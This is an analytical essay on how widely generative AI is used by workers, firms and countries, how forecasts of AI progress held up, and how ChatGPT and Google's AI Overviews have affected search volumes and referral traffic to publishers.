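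At work, Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* uses the economists' survey to measure hours as well as people:

| | Third quarter 2024 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
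| Work hours in which people used AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

If weekly users work about as many hours as everyone else, they used AI for 14.5% of their working hours in 2024 and 16% in 2026. On that assumption, about three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours came from new users and a quarter from heavier use by each user. Even with 39% adoption, 94% of American working hours still don't involve generative AI.

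People in the same job also use AI for different things. Equitable Growth reports that 87.3% of computer and information research scientists use AI at work, but the highest adoption rate for any single task in the economy is 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which the economists take as a sign that people learn to use it in one area and then try it in others. If so, workers will keep using AI for more tasks even after adoption levels off. However, enthusiasts probably started earlier and would use AI for more tasks anyway, so the six-month comparison alone isn't enough to show that learning is the cause. The economists also find that people whose jobs push them towards AI use it more outside work, which gives the learning explanation some further support.

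Companies differ in their AI use even more than workers do. In June 2026 the top tenth of OpenAI's business customers generated 8.3 times as many output tokens (the small units of text a model writes) per user as the typical customer, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026). *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026) reported a ratio of 2.6 in January. Token counts exaggerate how much people's habits have changed. An AI agent that writes code for an hour produces a lot of text while its user does something else, so a firm can move up this ranking by delegating a few long jobs.

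AI use can be widespread without being frequent. At Middlebury College, 82.7% of students used AI during the semester, but only 10.7% used it daily or almost daily, and 23.7% used it just a few times. Contractor and Reyes got answers from about a quarter of the student body. A separate survey by the student newspaper found a similar adoption rate of 85.2%.

### Why firms and workers give different answers

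The Census Bureau's survey of businesses shows much lower AI use than surveys of workers and executives do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at about 18% at the end of 2025. By December 2026 it had risen to a quarter, with more than 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. About 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, and an Atlanta Fed survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

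Very different adoption figures can all be accurate if they measure different things. Suppose an economy has 100 firms, 90 with five employees each and ten with 500 each. If only the ten large firms adopt AI, then 10% of firms have adopted it, but 92% of workers are employed by a firm that has. If half the staff of those ten firms use it, 46% of all workers use it. An analyst could accurately report 10%, 46% or 92%, but only the 46% is the share of workers who use AI.

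Other differences come from who answers and what they count as AI use. Workers often use free assistants without telling anyone, and an executive may not count a few employees drafting e-mails with ChatGPT as the company using AI. TechInformed lists these among the Federal Reserve's explanations, along with the possibility that respondents give answers that make them look good.

Surveys of workers also give different results. The Federal Reserve's household survey found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job in October 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026), well below the 41% that the economists found a month later. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that one of three recent surveys showed a fall in use at work, while Gallup and the economists both found it rising towards 50%. The upward trend looks more reliable than the level of use.

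### Outside the United States

ITIF reports that 36.8% of people across the OECD used generative AI tools in 2025, and that the share of firms using AI rose from 14.2% in 2024 to over 20%. In the European Union, 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI tools in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, estimated that adoption was above 50% in some countries but probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. OpenAI's 1.2 billion users therefore make up very different shares of the population in different countries.

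Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, compared AI and the internet at similar levels of use, which avoids having to choose start dates. For each country in the European Union's household technology survey, he took the share of people in 2025 who had used generative AI in the previous three months. He then found the year when internet use was closest to that share, allowing a difference of up to five percentage points. In Greece, for example, 44.1% of people used AI in 2025 and 44.4% used the internet in 2010. He compared the gap in use between people with high and low levels of education at the two dates.

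He could match 16 of 35 countries. The median gap in use between the most and least educated groups was 28.6 percentage points for AI, compared with 56.4 for the internet, and the gap was smaller for AI in 15 of the 16 countries. The evidence is weaker when the gap is measured as a ratio. The most educated were typically about 2.8 times as likely as the least educated to use AI, compared with 3.9 times for the internet, but this difference is no longer statistically significant after he removes five countries whose internet data start in the matching year.

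Europe also has many more graduates now than in 2005, so the same overall level of use implies different things about each education group. When Watanabe used matching methods that account for education, the AI gap was only 10 to 11 points smaller than the internet gap, instead of 27.6, and these checks covered just seven or eight countries. His analysis also leaves out most of northern and western Europe, because people there already used the internet more in the first years of data than they use AI now, so the finding is best read as describing countries where the internet arrived late. The matching years, 2003 to 2010, also suggest that AI's lead over the internet is larger in those countries than in the United States.

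*The Household Impact of Generative AI* finds from American home browsing data that richer and younger households took up ChatGPT faster, and that their lead over poorer and older ones widened up to the end of 2024. A smaller education gap at the same level of use therefore doesn't mean that gaps are closing.

The Bank of Korea surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports that 63.5% had ever used generative AI, 51.8% had used it for work and 37.4% had used it for work in the past week. Korea could be well ahead of the United States or roughly level with it, depending on which survey question is compared. Users said AI had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, although about half reported almost no saving. Across all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%, the same as the American economists found for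 late 2024.

Suh and Oh also asked how much work people produced, which most surveys leave out. The correlation between time saved and change in output was practically zero, at 0.008. They concluded that workers mostly used the saved time to rest at work. The answers rely on workers' memories, and few people can say precisely how much they would have produced without AI. Still, the result is a reason not to treat hours saved as extra output, let alone as lost demand for whatever the workers used before.

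### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI in the past two years. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. Todd suggests that expecting their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have worked well.

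Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In March 2025 he projected that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September, so the log error was −1.08. Calculated from the share of problems left unsolved (68% in his forecast, 6% in the outcome), the log error is +2.43.

Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it passed $100 billion in July. The log error is only −0.11 so far, but it will probably grow over the remaining five months.

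Todd graded his own forecasts. He had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and finding that he had been too cautious supports his general view, so a second assessment is useful. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts from another survey with what models could do at the end of 2025. The forecasters were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, predicting 40% against an actual score of 40.7%. They were too low by 12.6 points on a test of simple computer tasks and by 20 points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Like Todd, they erred on the low side, but by much less.

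This may be partly because Epoch AI looked at forecasts for a single year, while Todd's forecast ran for 21 months. Models had passed his 2026 figure by the end of 2025. If he assumed too slow a rate of improvement, the error would grow every month, as it did for forecasters who assumed too fast a rate for internet traffic. All these errors also come from the same surge in AI progress, so they are closer to one observation than to a dozen.

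None of these forecasts is about adoption. A benchmark score can rise fifty points in a year because a company trains a better model, but adoption rises only when people change what they do. Few forecasts of AI adoption name a population, a number and a date that has already passed. Bengio and colleagues drew on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs expert forecasting panels, but their projections run to 2030, so nobody can score them yet.

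*Exposure scores* are the nearest substitute. Researchers built them to predict which jobs and tasks AI would affect most, and Equitable Growth compares them with the share of workers who use it. Depending on the score, they explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. They predicted 61% adoption among medical secretaries and administrative assistants, but only 16.8% use AI. Among people who repair computers and office machines, 75.7% use it, about twice the predicted rate. The predictions tended to be too high for office work that involves sensitive records and too low for jobs where people can decide how to work. Because the errors run in both directions, better AI models may not remove them.

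Suppose a forecaster in the spring of 2025 saw that 52% of working-age Americans used AI, noted that 52% of adults had been online in 2000, and assumed that AI would follow the internet's path. She would have predicted 61% for 2028, but AI reached that level in 2026, two years earlier. Extending the trend in the economists' survey in a straight line would have been much more accurate. Growth between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025 implies 61.5% a year later, and the actual figure was 61.8%. A forecaster who had stopped one quarter earlier would have predicted 56.4%, because growth was slower in the first two quarters. With about 5,000 respondents in each round, differences of a point or two between quarters may be chance, so the close match is partly luck.

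Between May and July 2026, executives in seven countries were surveyed about how they expected their businesses to use AI over the next three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Their forecasts can be checked later. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some. Firms in most countries expected to use generative AI less, and American, British and German firms expected the largest drops. Unlike outside forecasters, these executives have seen their own companies' results. But they are forecasting a reversal while surveys of individuals still show steady growth, and Forrester's experience after 2009 suggests that people who have just been disappointed expect too little.

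### Do people overestimate the short run?

People who doubt forecasts about AI often cite Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. A similar idea appears in the 1965 book *Libraries of the Future*, where the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider described it as a modern maxim. He wrote that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. His version is easier to test because it specifies the number of years.

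The short-run half of the saying fits some of the internet forecasts but not others. PwC's e-book forecasts were too high, as were Forrester's for online shopping at the peak of the boom, but Forrester's forecasts before the boom and after the recession were too low. The short-run forecasts of AI capabilities and revenue that Todd scored were mostly too low. Lowering every forecast for those 18 months, as Amara's law suggests, would have made nearly all of them worse, except for the company leaders' predictions.

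Testing the whole saying is harder because it requires the same people to forecast the same thing for both a near and a distant date, which hardly any forecasters in the historical record did. Without such pairs, a reader can match an optimist's short-run forecast with a more cautious person's long-run forecast, and the saying will seem to hold. Amara's version also gives no dates, so its defenders can always call a forecast that proved too low a long-run one.

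Amara's law may hold up better as a claim about effects, which is how Amara put it. The forecasts that proved too low were about what AI models can do and how much customers will pay for them. The effects on ordinary work are still modest: American workers report that AI saves them 2.2% of their hours. Whether people overestimated these effects depends on what they predicted and for when, and few of those predictions have reached their target dates. Gartner's forecast about search engines is one that has.

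## Have AI assistants replaced search engines?

Gartner predicted in its February 2024 press release that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026, and that search marketing would lose market share to chatbots and other "virtual agents". In the headline, Gartner left out the word "traditional" and named AI as the cause. Gartner analyst Alan Antin, in the release, called generative AI tools "substitute answer engines" that were replacing queries people might once have typed into a search engine.

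Gartner's forecast leaves out details needed to score it. "Volume" could mean queries, visits, users or clicks on adverts. "Traditional" could cover everything people do on Google, Bing and Yahoo, or only the searches that return a list of links with no AI answer above it. Gartner named no country or base year. It also didn't say whether the 25% was a fall from an earlier level or, like Forrester's 18% for newspapers, from an expected one.

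Antin's explanation also doesn't match the number, because he described substitution and the number covers only the searches people still make on search engines. If people ask machines more questions every year, a search engine can lose many of them to ChatGPT and still handle more than before.

A careful grader would have picked one measure in 2024 and waited for the results. Nobody seems to have done that, and the main figures are now too well known for anyone to pick a measure without knowing what it will show. Trying several measures is therefore fairer, and it shows how much the verdict depends on the choice.

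### Google's own numbers

The simplest interpretation compares the number of queries on all conventional search engines worldwide with the number in early 2024. Google's query volume largely determines that total. Fortune reports that Google's share of search traffic has slipped below 90%, which leaves roughly a tenth for its rivals. If every rival had lost all its users while Google's volume stayed the same, the total would have fallen by not much more than 10%.

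Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that search queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google also says that its search volume is at an all-time high, according to Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). Pichai didn't give the growth rate, and he was addressing investors, so the size of the increase is unknown. The direction is still enough to score Gartner's forecast. Gartner expected search volume to fall to 75% of its old level and the outcome was at least 100%, so the signed log error is −0.29 or lower, which means that Gartner expected chatbots to displace search engines faster than they did.

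Google's advertising figures support the same conclusion, though less strongly than at the start of the year. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, to $63.35 billion. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports 8% more clicks on adverts and a 4% higher cost per click, which together account for the 12%. But search revenue had grown 19% in the first quarter (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and 17% in the second (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Clicks also grew more slowly in the third quarter than over the first nine months as a whole, when they rose 11%.

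Query growth sped up while revenue growth slowed. In *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow*, the search writer Duane Forrester (2026) argues that use of AI Mode, Google's chat-style version of search, is growing faster than its revenue. He thinks all but one of the reasons Google gave for the slowdown are temporary. Newspapers' finances also looked healthy in 1999, so the 12% figure is weak evidence that Google's income is safe, though it is strong evidence that the income has not collapsed on Gartner's timetable.

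Gartner's prediction about market share is harder to prove wrong. Gartner gave no number, so almost any outcome would count as correct. ChatGPT carried no adverts in February 2024 and now does, so any money advertisers spend there raises the chatbots' share from nothing. Search marketing can also lose share while its revenue rises, if the whole market grows faster.

### A 29% figure that measures something else

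In July 2026 the marketing agency Fractl and the trade site Search Engine Land published a study of search keywords that seems to confirm Gartner's forecast. PPC Land, which covers online advertising, reported that search volume had fallen 29% in a year and that the forecast had already been "surpassed".

Fractl took 1,010,848 keywords from Semrush, a company that estimates search volumes. Each keyword drew at least 10,000 searches a month, and the set covered 379 brands in eight industries. Over the year to April 2026, 285,489 of the keywords lost volume. Those keywords account for about 10.29 billion of the set's 35.4 billion monthly searches, or 29%. That share would be the same whether the keywords had lost 2% of their searches or 90%.

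Another 140,835 keywords grew, and they account for 10.31 billion searches a month, also 29% of the total. Fractl reported a net change of plus 16.8 million searches and called demand "essentially flat". That rules out the idea that search shrank by 29%. But the 16.8 million appears to be the difference between the two totals, in which case it has the same flaw as the 29% figure. Total searches would be well up if the shrinking keywords had lost a tenth of their searches and the growing ones had gained half, and well down if those fractions were reversed. Fractl's two totals could be the same in both cases, so they can't show that search stayed flat.

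The choice of keywords also matters. Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones, according to Kanchwala in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. People seldom write identical long queries, so these rarely reach 10,000 searches a month. As people replace short queries such as "best running shoes" with detailed descriptions of what they need, searches for popular short keywords will fall even if everybody searches more.

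The comparison between kinds of search is more useful than the total. By Fractl's measure, searches that compare products ("X vs. Y") did worst, at 36%, and searches for general information did best, at 19%, although most marketers had expected chatbots to take simple factual questions first. Financial technology was the worst-hit industry, at 37.7%, and lifestyle the least affected, at 15.2%. Fractl concluded that brands should move their budgets to the keywords that are still growing. It sells marketing services, so it had an interest in reporting upheaval that an agency could help with, but its data come from Semrush and anyone with a subscription could repeat the count.

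Fractl also surveyed 1,004 American consumers. Seventy percent said they used AI tools more than they had a year earlier, but only 17% said they used traditional search less. About two-thirds had moved at least one kind of task from Google to an AI tool, most often how-to guides (32%) and health questions (29%), and least often looking up a local business (10%). People are poor at remembering how often they search, but the answers are consistent with most people moving a few tasks to a chatbot and still using search for everything else.

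### What households did after taking up ChatGPT

Browsing records don't rely on people's memories. Padilla and colleagues studied records from 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT mostly answered from what its model had learned in training, so their data can't show what happens once an assistant searches the web itself. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) covers the period when web search became widely available in ChatGPT. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to paying subscribers on October 31, 2024, to logged-in free users on December 16, and to everyone else on February 5, 2025.

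Shi and colleagues followed 45,386 American households from October 2024 to July 2025, using desktop browsing records from the measurement firm Comscore. In their analysis, 1,008 households began using ChatGPT regularly. The researchers counted each household's weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo before and after it adopted ChatGPT, and compared the change with that in households that adopted it later. Later adopters are a better comparison than people who never adopt, who may differ in many ways. The table gives the estimated change in weekly searches per household and, in brackets, that change as a percentage of the group's average before adoption.

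| Weeks after adoption | All adopters | Adopted before February 5, 2025 | Adopted from February 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | +8.8 (+25%) | +13.0 (+35%) | +6.2 (+18%) |
| 4–19 | −5.7 (−16%) | −0.5 (−1%) | −14.8 (−43%) |
| 20–30 | −13.8 (−39%) | −13.7 (−37%) | No separate estimate |

Households searched more when they first took up ChatGPT, but by weeks 20 to 30 after adoption they searched about 39% less than before, with a margin of error from roughly 13% to 65%. The estimate rests mainly on the 366 households that adopted before February 2025, because the records end too soon for most of the others.

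The fall in searching came sooner among households that adopted after ChatGPT Search was open to everyone, as one would expect if the search feature was replacing search engines. But Shi and colleagues describe the statistics behind this comparison as exploratory because they chose the method after trying alternatives, and the two groups' searching had already diverged somewhat before adoption.

The 39% drop in searches measured among ChatGPT users can't be applied to everyone who uses generative AI. If the 62% of working-age Americans who use it each cut their searches by 39%, total searches would fall by 24%, almost exactly Gartner's number. But the 62% includes people who use AI a few times a year, while the 39% comes from households that used ChatGPT regularly on a desktop computer. Google also reports record search volume. If the calculation were right, the other 38% of people would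 have had to search about 63% more just to keep the total level, which is hard to believe.

The early rise in searching suggests that people may take up ChatGPT when they need information, for example about a new course or a house move. Their searches would then fall anyway once they had found it. Shi and colleagues detected no rise in searching in the weeks before adoption, which is some evidence against this, but they acknowledge that households choose when to start and that changing needs could also affect searching.

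### The February 2025 expansion

To get around this, Shi and colleagues used a change whose timing the households hadn't chosen. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to people without accounts in February 2025, households that already used ChatGPT anonymously gained access immediately. The researchers compared 945 of these households with 429 that used Google's Gemini and had never used ChatGPT. Both groups already used AI assistants, so general enthusiasm for AI should not explain a difference between them.

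ChatGPT use rose by 0.117 sessions per household per week. Conventional searching did not detectably change. The estimated change is 0.00 searches a week, but the margin of error is nearly four searches either way, so searching could have fallen or risen moderately.

The average also combines different results for light and heavy searchers. Shi and colleagues divided the households at the median of 18.5 searches a week before the expansion. Households below the median made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a fall of 35.8%. For those above it, the estimate was a rise of 2.9 a week, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.038).

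The 35.8% fall is odd given how little ChatGPT use rose. The lighter searchers added about 0.11 ChatGPT sessions a week and dropped 3.7 searches a week, or about 34 searches for every extra session. Perhaps their existing sessions became better substitutes once ChatGPT could look things up, so that people stopped checking its answers on Google. People may also have moved to ChatGPT on their phones, which the desktop records miss. Or the lighter searchers among the Gemini users may have happened to search Google more that spring, which would make the ChatGPT users look as if they had cut back. With only a few hundred households in each group, we can't tell which explanation is right.

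The kinds of website that lost visits from search engines are a clue to what ChatGPT replaced. After the expansion, these visits fell by about 46% for online tools, such as maths solvers, and by about 27% for brands' own sites. They did not change detectably for social media. A chatbot can do a calculation or compare two phones, but someone who wants to watch a particular video has to visit the site that hosts it. However, the two declines are significant only at the loose 10% level, and they are not significant when Shi and colleagues use a different statistical method.

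Many people will know this study from its first version, from July 2026, which reported a much firmer result. In that version, access to ChatGPT Search cut conventional searches by 9.4%, rising to 17.0% after twenty weeks. It pooled 3,882 households from all three stages of the rollout and compared them with households that had used neither ChatGPT nor Claude. Shi and colleagues already suspected that these non-users differed from ChatGPT users in ways the weighting didn't remove. When they compared two groups of existing ChatGPT users instead, the fall after twenty weeks was 8.2%.

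The November 2026 version kept only the February expansion for this test and switched to Gemini users as the comparison. It no longer found evidence that the rollout made the average household search less. The old estimate of 3.1 fewer searches a week is still within the new estimate's margin of error, so the new result doesn't rule it out. Forecasters who built models on the 9.4% figure in the summer should remove it.

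Even the strongest of these results covers only desktop use in the United States up to July 2025. ChatGPT has since gained hundreds of millions of users, and its search feature has probably improved. Households in the same data searched less each month from March to July 2025 while their use of ChatGPT rose, but searching on home computers may well dip in summer for reasons unrelated to AI.

### One-fifth of Google

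OpenAI has more recent data, but also an interest in presenting it favorably. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer product, said that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached roughly one-fifth of Google's query volume. Schwartz found this surprising, given Google's record volume. ChatGPT's share and Google's record can both be real if people are asking more questions altogether.

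Fry counted a search whenever a question led ChatGPT to look something up on the web. He left out tasks such as defining a term or giving simple instructions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese article that relays The Verge's reporting. Those tasks are some of the most likely to replace a Google search. Fractl lists "what is X" and "how to X" among the four query patterns that account for most of the displacement it found. Fry's count for ChatGPT is therefore lower than a full count of substitutes would be.

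Fry didn't say where his figure for Google came from, and OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether his total for Google includes AI Mode, image searches or follow-up questions.

An earlier Gizmodo article cites an estimate of 14 to 16 billion Google searches a day. Fry's figure of a fifth would be about 3 billion a day, or some 17 a week for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, which is high but not implausible. When ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day, Gizmodo put that at a sixth of Google's volume. The change from a sixth to a fifth should not be projected forward as a trend, because Gizmodo counted every prompt, including requests for poems, while Fry counted only those that triggered a web search.

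If the one-fifth figure is accurate, it can be used to estimate the most that ChatGPT could have taken from Google. Suppose Google handles 100 queries for every 20 ChatGPT searches, and all 20 would otherwise have gone to Google. Without ChatGPT, Google would have handled 120 queries, so it has lost 17%. For a loss of 25%, ChatGPT would need a third of Google's volume. However, one ChatGPT question may replace several attempts at wording a Google search. If each question replaces two searches, Google has lost 40 out of 140 queries, or 29%.

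If Gartner's forecast 25% drop is measured against a world without chatbots, it could be about right. It could equally be several times too high, if most ChatGPT searches are for things nobody would have googled. The data can't settle this, because nobody can observe how many searches people would have made without ChatGPT. A forecast that can be right only in this sense is not much use to the marketers Gartner was addressing, who wanted to know how many searches there would be.

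ChatGPT has passed the search engines other than Google. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that Bing had about 3% of the market, and the journalist Alex Kantrowitz puts it at 5%. Based on those figures and OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT is several times Bing's size. Perplexity, a start-up built around AI search, was much smaller when Fortune described it, with close to a billion queries a month, a number Google handles in under two hours.

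Searches are also hard to count because AI assistants can use search engines themselves. ChatGPT's search probably relies heavily on Microsoft's Bing as well as on OpenAI's own index, 凤凰网 reports, and some people suspect that OpenAI sends part of the traffic to Google. If so, a question that someone asks ChatGPT instead of a traditional search engine can still reach one. Someone grading a forecast by counting requests to Bing might conclude that traditional search was growing rapidly, even if people were switching to ChatGPT.

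### When the incumbent adopts the same technology

Gartner's forecast treated search engines and chatbots as separate, but the distinction was already blurring in 2024. In May of that year, three months after the press release, Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the usual links, to American users in general. It later added AI Mode. By July 2026 Pichai was describing "one seamless search experience" across the two, and Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, writes that both are merging with traditional search into a single product.

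This makes "traditional search engine volume" nearly impossible to pin down. Suppose Google handled 100 queries in early 2024 and handles 110 now, and 35 of the 110 produce an AI answer at the top of the page. If all queries count, search has grown 10%. If those 35 are left out, traditional search has fallen 25%, to 75 queries, exactly as Gartner predicted. An analyst could defend either conclusion with accurate numbers, and users would not notice which definition applied, since they typed their questions into the same box.

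The European Commission designates ChatGPT a search engine, as Shi and colleagues point out. By that definition, someone who moves from Google to ChatGPT has changed search engines, much as people once left AltaVista for Google, and search engine volume has not fallen.

Forecasts about the internet's threat to universities and newspapers were similarly hard to grade because both went online themselves. The forecasters had assumed these institutions would stay the same.

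Google was slow to move at first. Nick Fox, who oversees Google's search business, told Smith (2026), in *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, that ChatGPT's success in 2022 surprised him because the product was slow and often inaccurate. He still thinks Google was right not to rush out a rival. Fortune judges that the company was then forced into the most radical changes to its core search product in two decades. If that is correct, Antin was right about the threat but did not expect Google to be the one to respond to it. Much of the switch from links to AI answers that he expected has happened, but on Google.

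A company that adopts a new technology may still lose the income it earned from the old one. Google is in a strong position to avoid this, because its AI answers cost searchers nothing extra and it can show adverts beside them. The slowdown in growth from 19% to 12% over three quarters is the first possible sign of such a loss. It could also be temporary, since three quarters is a short period and Google gave other reasons for the slowdown.

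To avoid all this, a forecaster could name the company, the quantity and the two dates, for example by comparing Google's worldwide queries in the last quarter of 2026 with those in the last quarter of 2023, and specify whether to include queries that produce an AI answer. Google could easily check such a forecast, but outsiders could not, because it doesn't publish that breakdown. The definition matters less to the owners of other websites, because they can lose a visitor whether Google answers a question on its own page or ChatGPT answers it. Shi and colleagues found that 31.1% of Google queries led to a visit to another site, compared with 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions.

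## What AI answers have done to publishers and reference sites

For about twenty years, website owners let Google copy their pages for free because Google sent them readers. Nobody signed an agreement, as PPC Land's *Publishers threaten to cut Google off as ad supply falls* (2026) notes, but few owners saw a reason to question the arrangement. A *referral* is a visit that begins with a click in a search engine or an AI assistant. AI answers can reduce referrals even if people search as much as ever.

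Suppose someone wants to know how long to boil an artichoke. A few years ago, she would have clicked through from Google to a recipe site, scrolled past adverts to find the time, and perhaps read a second recipe or signed up for the newsletter. Now Google's model combines text from several recipe sites into a sentence at the top of the page, and she leaves without visiting any of them. The sites that supplied the text lose the visit, the advertising income and a possible subscriber, while their costs stay the same. A site written by volunteers, such as Wikipedia, may also lose someone who would have corrected a mistake and stayed to write more.

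AI Overviews link to their sources, but Pew Research Center found that people clicked on one of those links just 1% of the time, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse*. Site owners can use "snippet controls" to limit what Google displays from their pages, and a Google spokesperson told Digiday that this doesn't remove a site from search. It probably doesn't bring readers back, though, because Google can answer their questions from other sites.

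### What happened when researchers hid the AI Overviews

Comparing searches with and without an AI Overview is a risky way to measure lost clicks, because Google decides which searches get one, and people who want a simple fact might not have clicked on anything anyway. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension on their desktop computers and kept it for up to two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews for 374 of them and moved the ordinary results up, changed nothing for another 396, and sent the other 295 to Google's AI Mode for every query.

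The table compares the first two groups, using the April version of the paper. "Clicks" means clicks to outside websites, leaving out adverts.

| | AI Overviews visible | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, where Google produced an AI Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches that ended without a click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, where Google produced none | 0.63 | 0.66 |
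| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

An AI Overview reduced clicks by about 38% and made a search 33% more likely to end without a click. Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June, and PPC Land gives the new figures as 39.8% and 34.5%. Both versions use searches with hidden AI Overviews as the baseline. With Google's normal page as the baseline, the same result is that hiding the summary raised clicks by about 60%.

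The last row matters more to website owners. Google produced an AI Overview for only about 42% of searches, so the loss over all searches was about 19%. Counted per person, among people who stayed for the full two weeks, it was about 15%. The third row is a check on the method, because the extension had nothing to hide on those searches. The two groups clicked about equally often on them.

Nearly all the loss came from AI Overviews at the top of the page, where people made 0.32 clicks per search instead of 0.60. Hiding summaries that Google placed lower down made no difference. Google chose the positions, so differences between the questions might explain some of this. With a summary at the top, the first ordinary result got about half as many clicks, 0.12 per search instead of 0.23. That may be why Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, found a 58% drop for top-ranking pages in February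 2026.

The experiment also suggests that simply comparing searches with and without AI summaries was not very misleading. Pew had reported that people clicked on ordinary results about half as often when a summary appeared, and Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". In the experiment, people who saw Google's normal pages clicked 40% less on searches with an AI Overview than on searches without one. The randomised estimate was 38%, so differences between the searches themselves explained little of the gap, at least among these participants.

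Agarwal and Sen found no clear evidence that AI Overviews make people search more. Over two weeks, participants whose summaries were hidden made about five fewer searches than the others, who averaged 98. The margin of error is about 17 searches either way, so the study could have missed a moderate increase. It also found no detectable change in clicks on adverts, but people click on so few that a small change would be hard to find. If that result holds, Google keeps its advertising income while publishers lose visitors when a summary appears.

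Google says AI Overviews send publishers better visitors, and Liz Reid, then its vice president of product for search, described the remaining clicks as "higher-quality". For the June version of their paper, Agarwal and Sen checked whether people returned to the results page, left within ten seconds or spent less time on the site. People with and without AI Overviews behaved alike on all three measures, so the visits that AI Overviews prevented seem to have been about as good as the ones that remained.

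Hiding the summaries also made no difference to how people rated Google. Both groups gave it about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction and nearly identical ratings for quality and ease of use. Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving the experience of searching. I put more weight on the finding about traffic than on the one about experience.

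Over 95% of participants hadn't noticed any change or weren't sure, and someone who saves five seconds on a search is unlikely to remember it when filling in a survey two weeks later.

The people sent to AI Mode clicked even less, 0.36 times per search, and rated their satisfaction with Google more than a point lower. Many uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so those who remained were probably the most tolerant. People who choose AI Mode for themselves may well like it more.

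### Publishers' traffic

The experiment covers two weeks of desktop searches and every kind of website. The best long-run evidence on publishers comes from Chartbeat, an analytics company that counts page views for its customers in more than 70 countries. Chartbeat found that Google Search sent hundreds of publishers 40% fewer visits in July 2026 than a year earlier (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). The fall was twice as steep as the previous year's. If the earlier fall was about 20%, publishers lost a little over half their visits from Google Search in two years.

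That is more than AI Overviews alone should have caused, if the experiment is a good guide. They cut clicks across all searches by 15 to 19%, and Google had already been showing them to Americans for more than a year when Chartbeat's twelve months began. Even going from no AI Overviews to one on every search would have cut clicks by only about 40%. Google says people are searching more, which should have increased referrals.

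Several things could explain the gap. More people now use AI Mode, and some take their questions to ChatGPT, which seldom sends them to a website. Publishers may also lose more than the average site, because Agarwal and Sen's June version detected the effect in searches for information but not in searches for a particular website or a purchase. Changes in how Google ranks pages, or a quieter year for news, would reduce referrals even without AI.

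Small publishers lost the largest share of their search traffic. Over two years, search referrals fell 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% for medium-sized sites and 22% for those with more than 100,000, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Readers can go straight to a newspaper they know by name, but a small site on a narrow subject depends on people finding it when they search for an answer.

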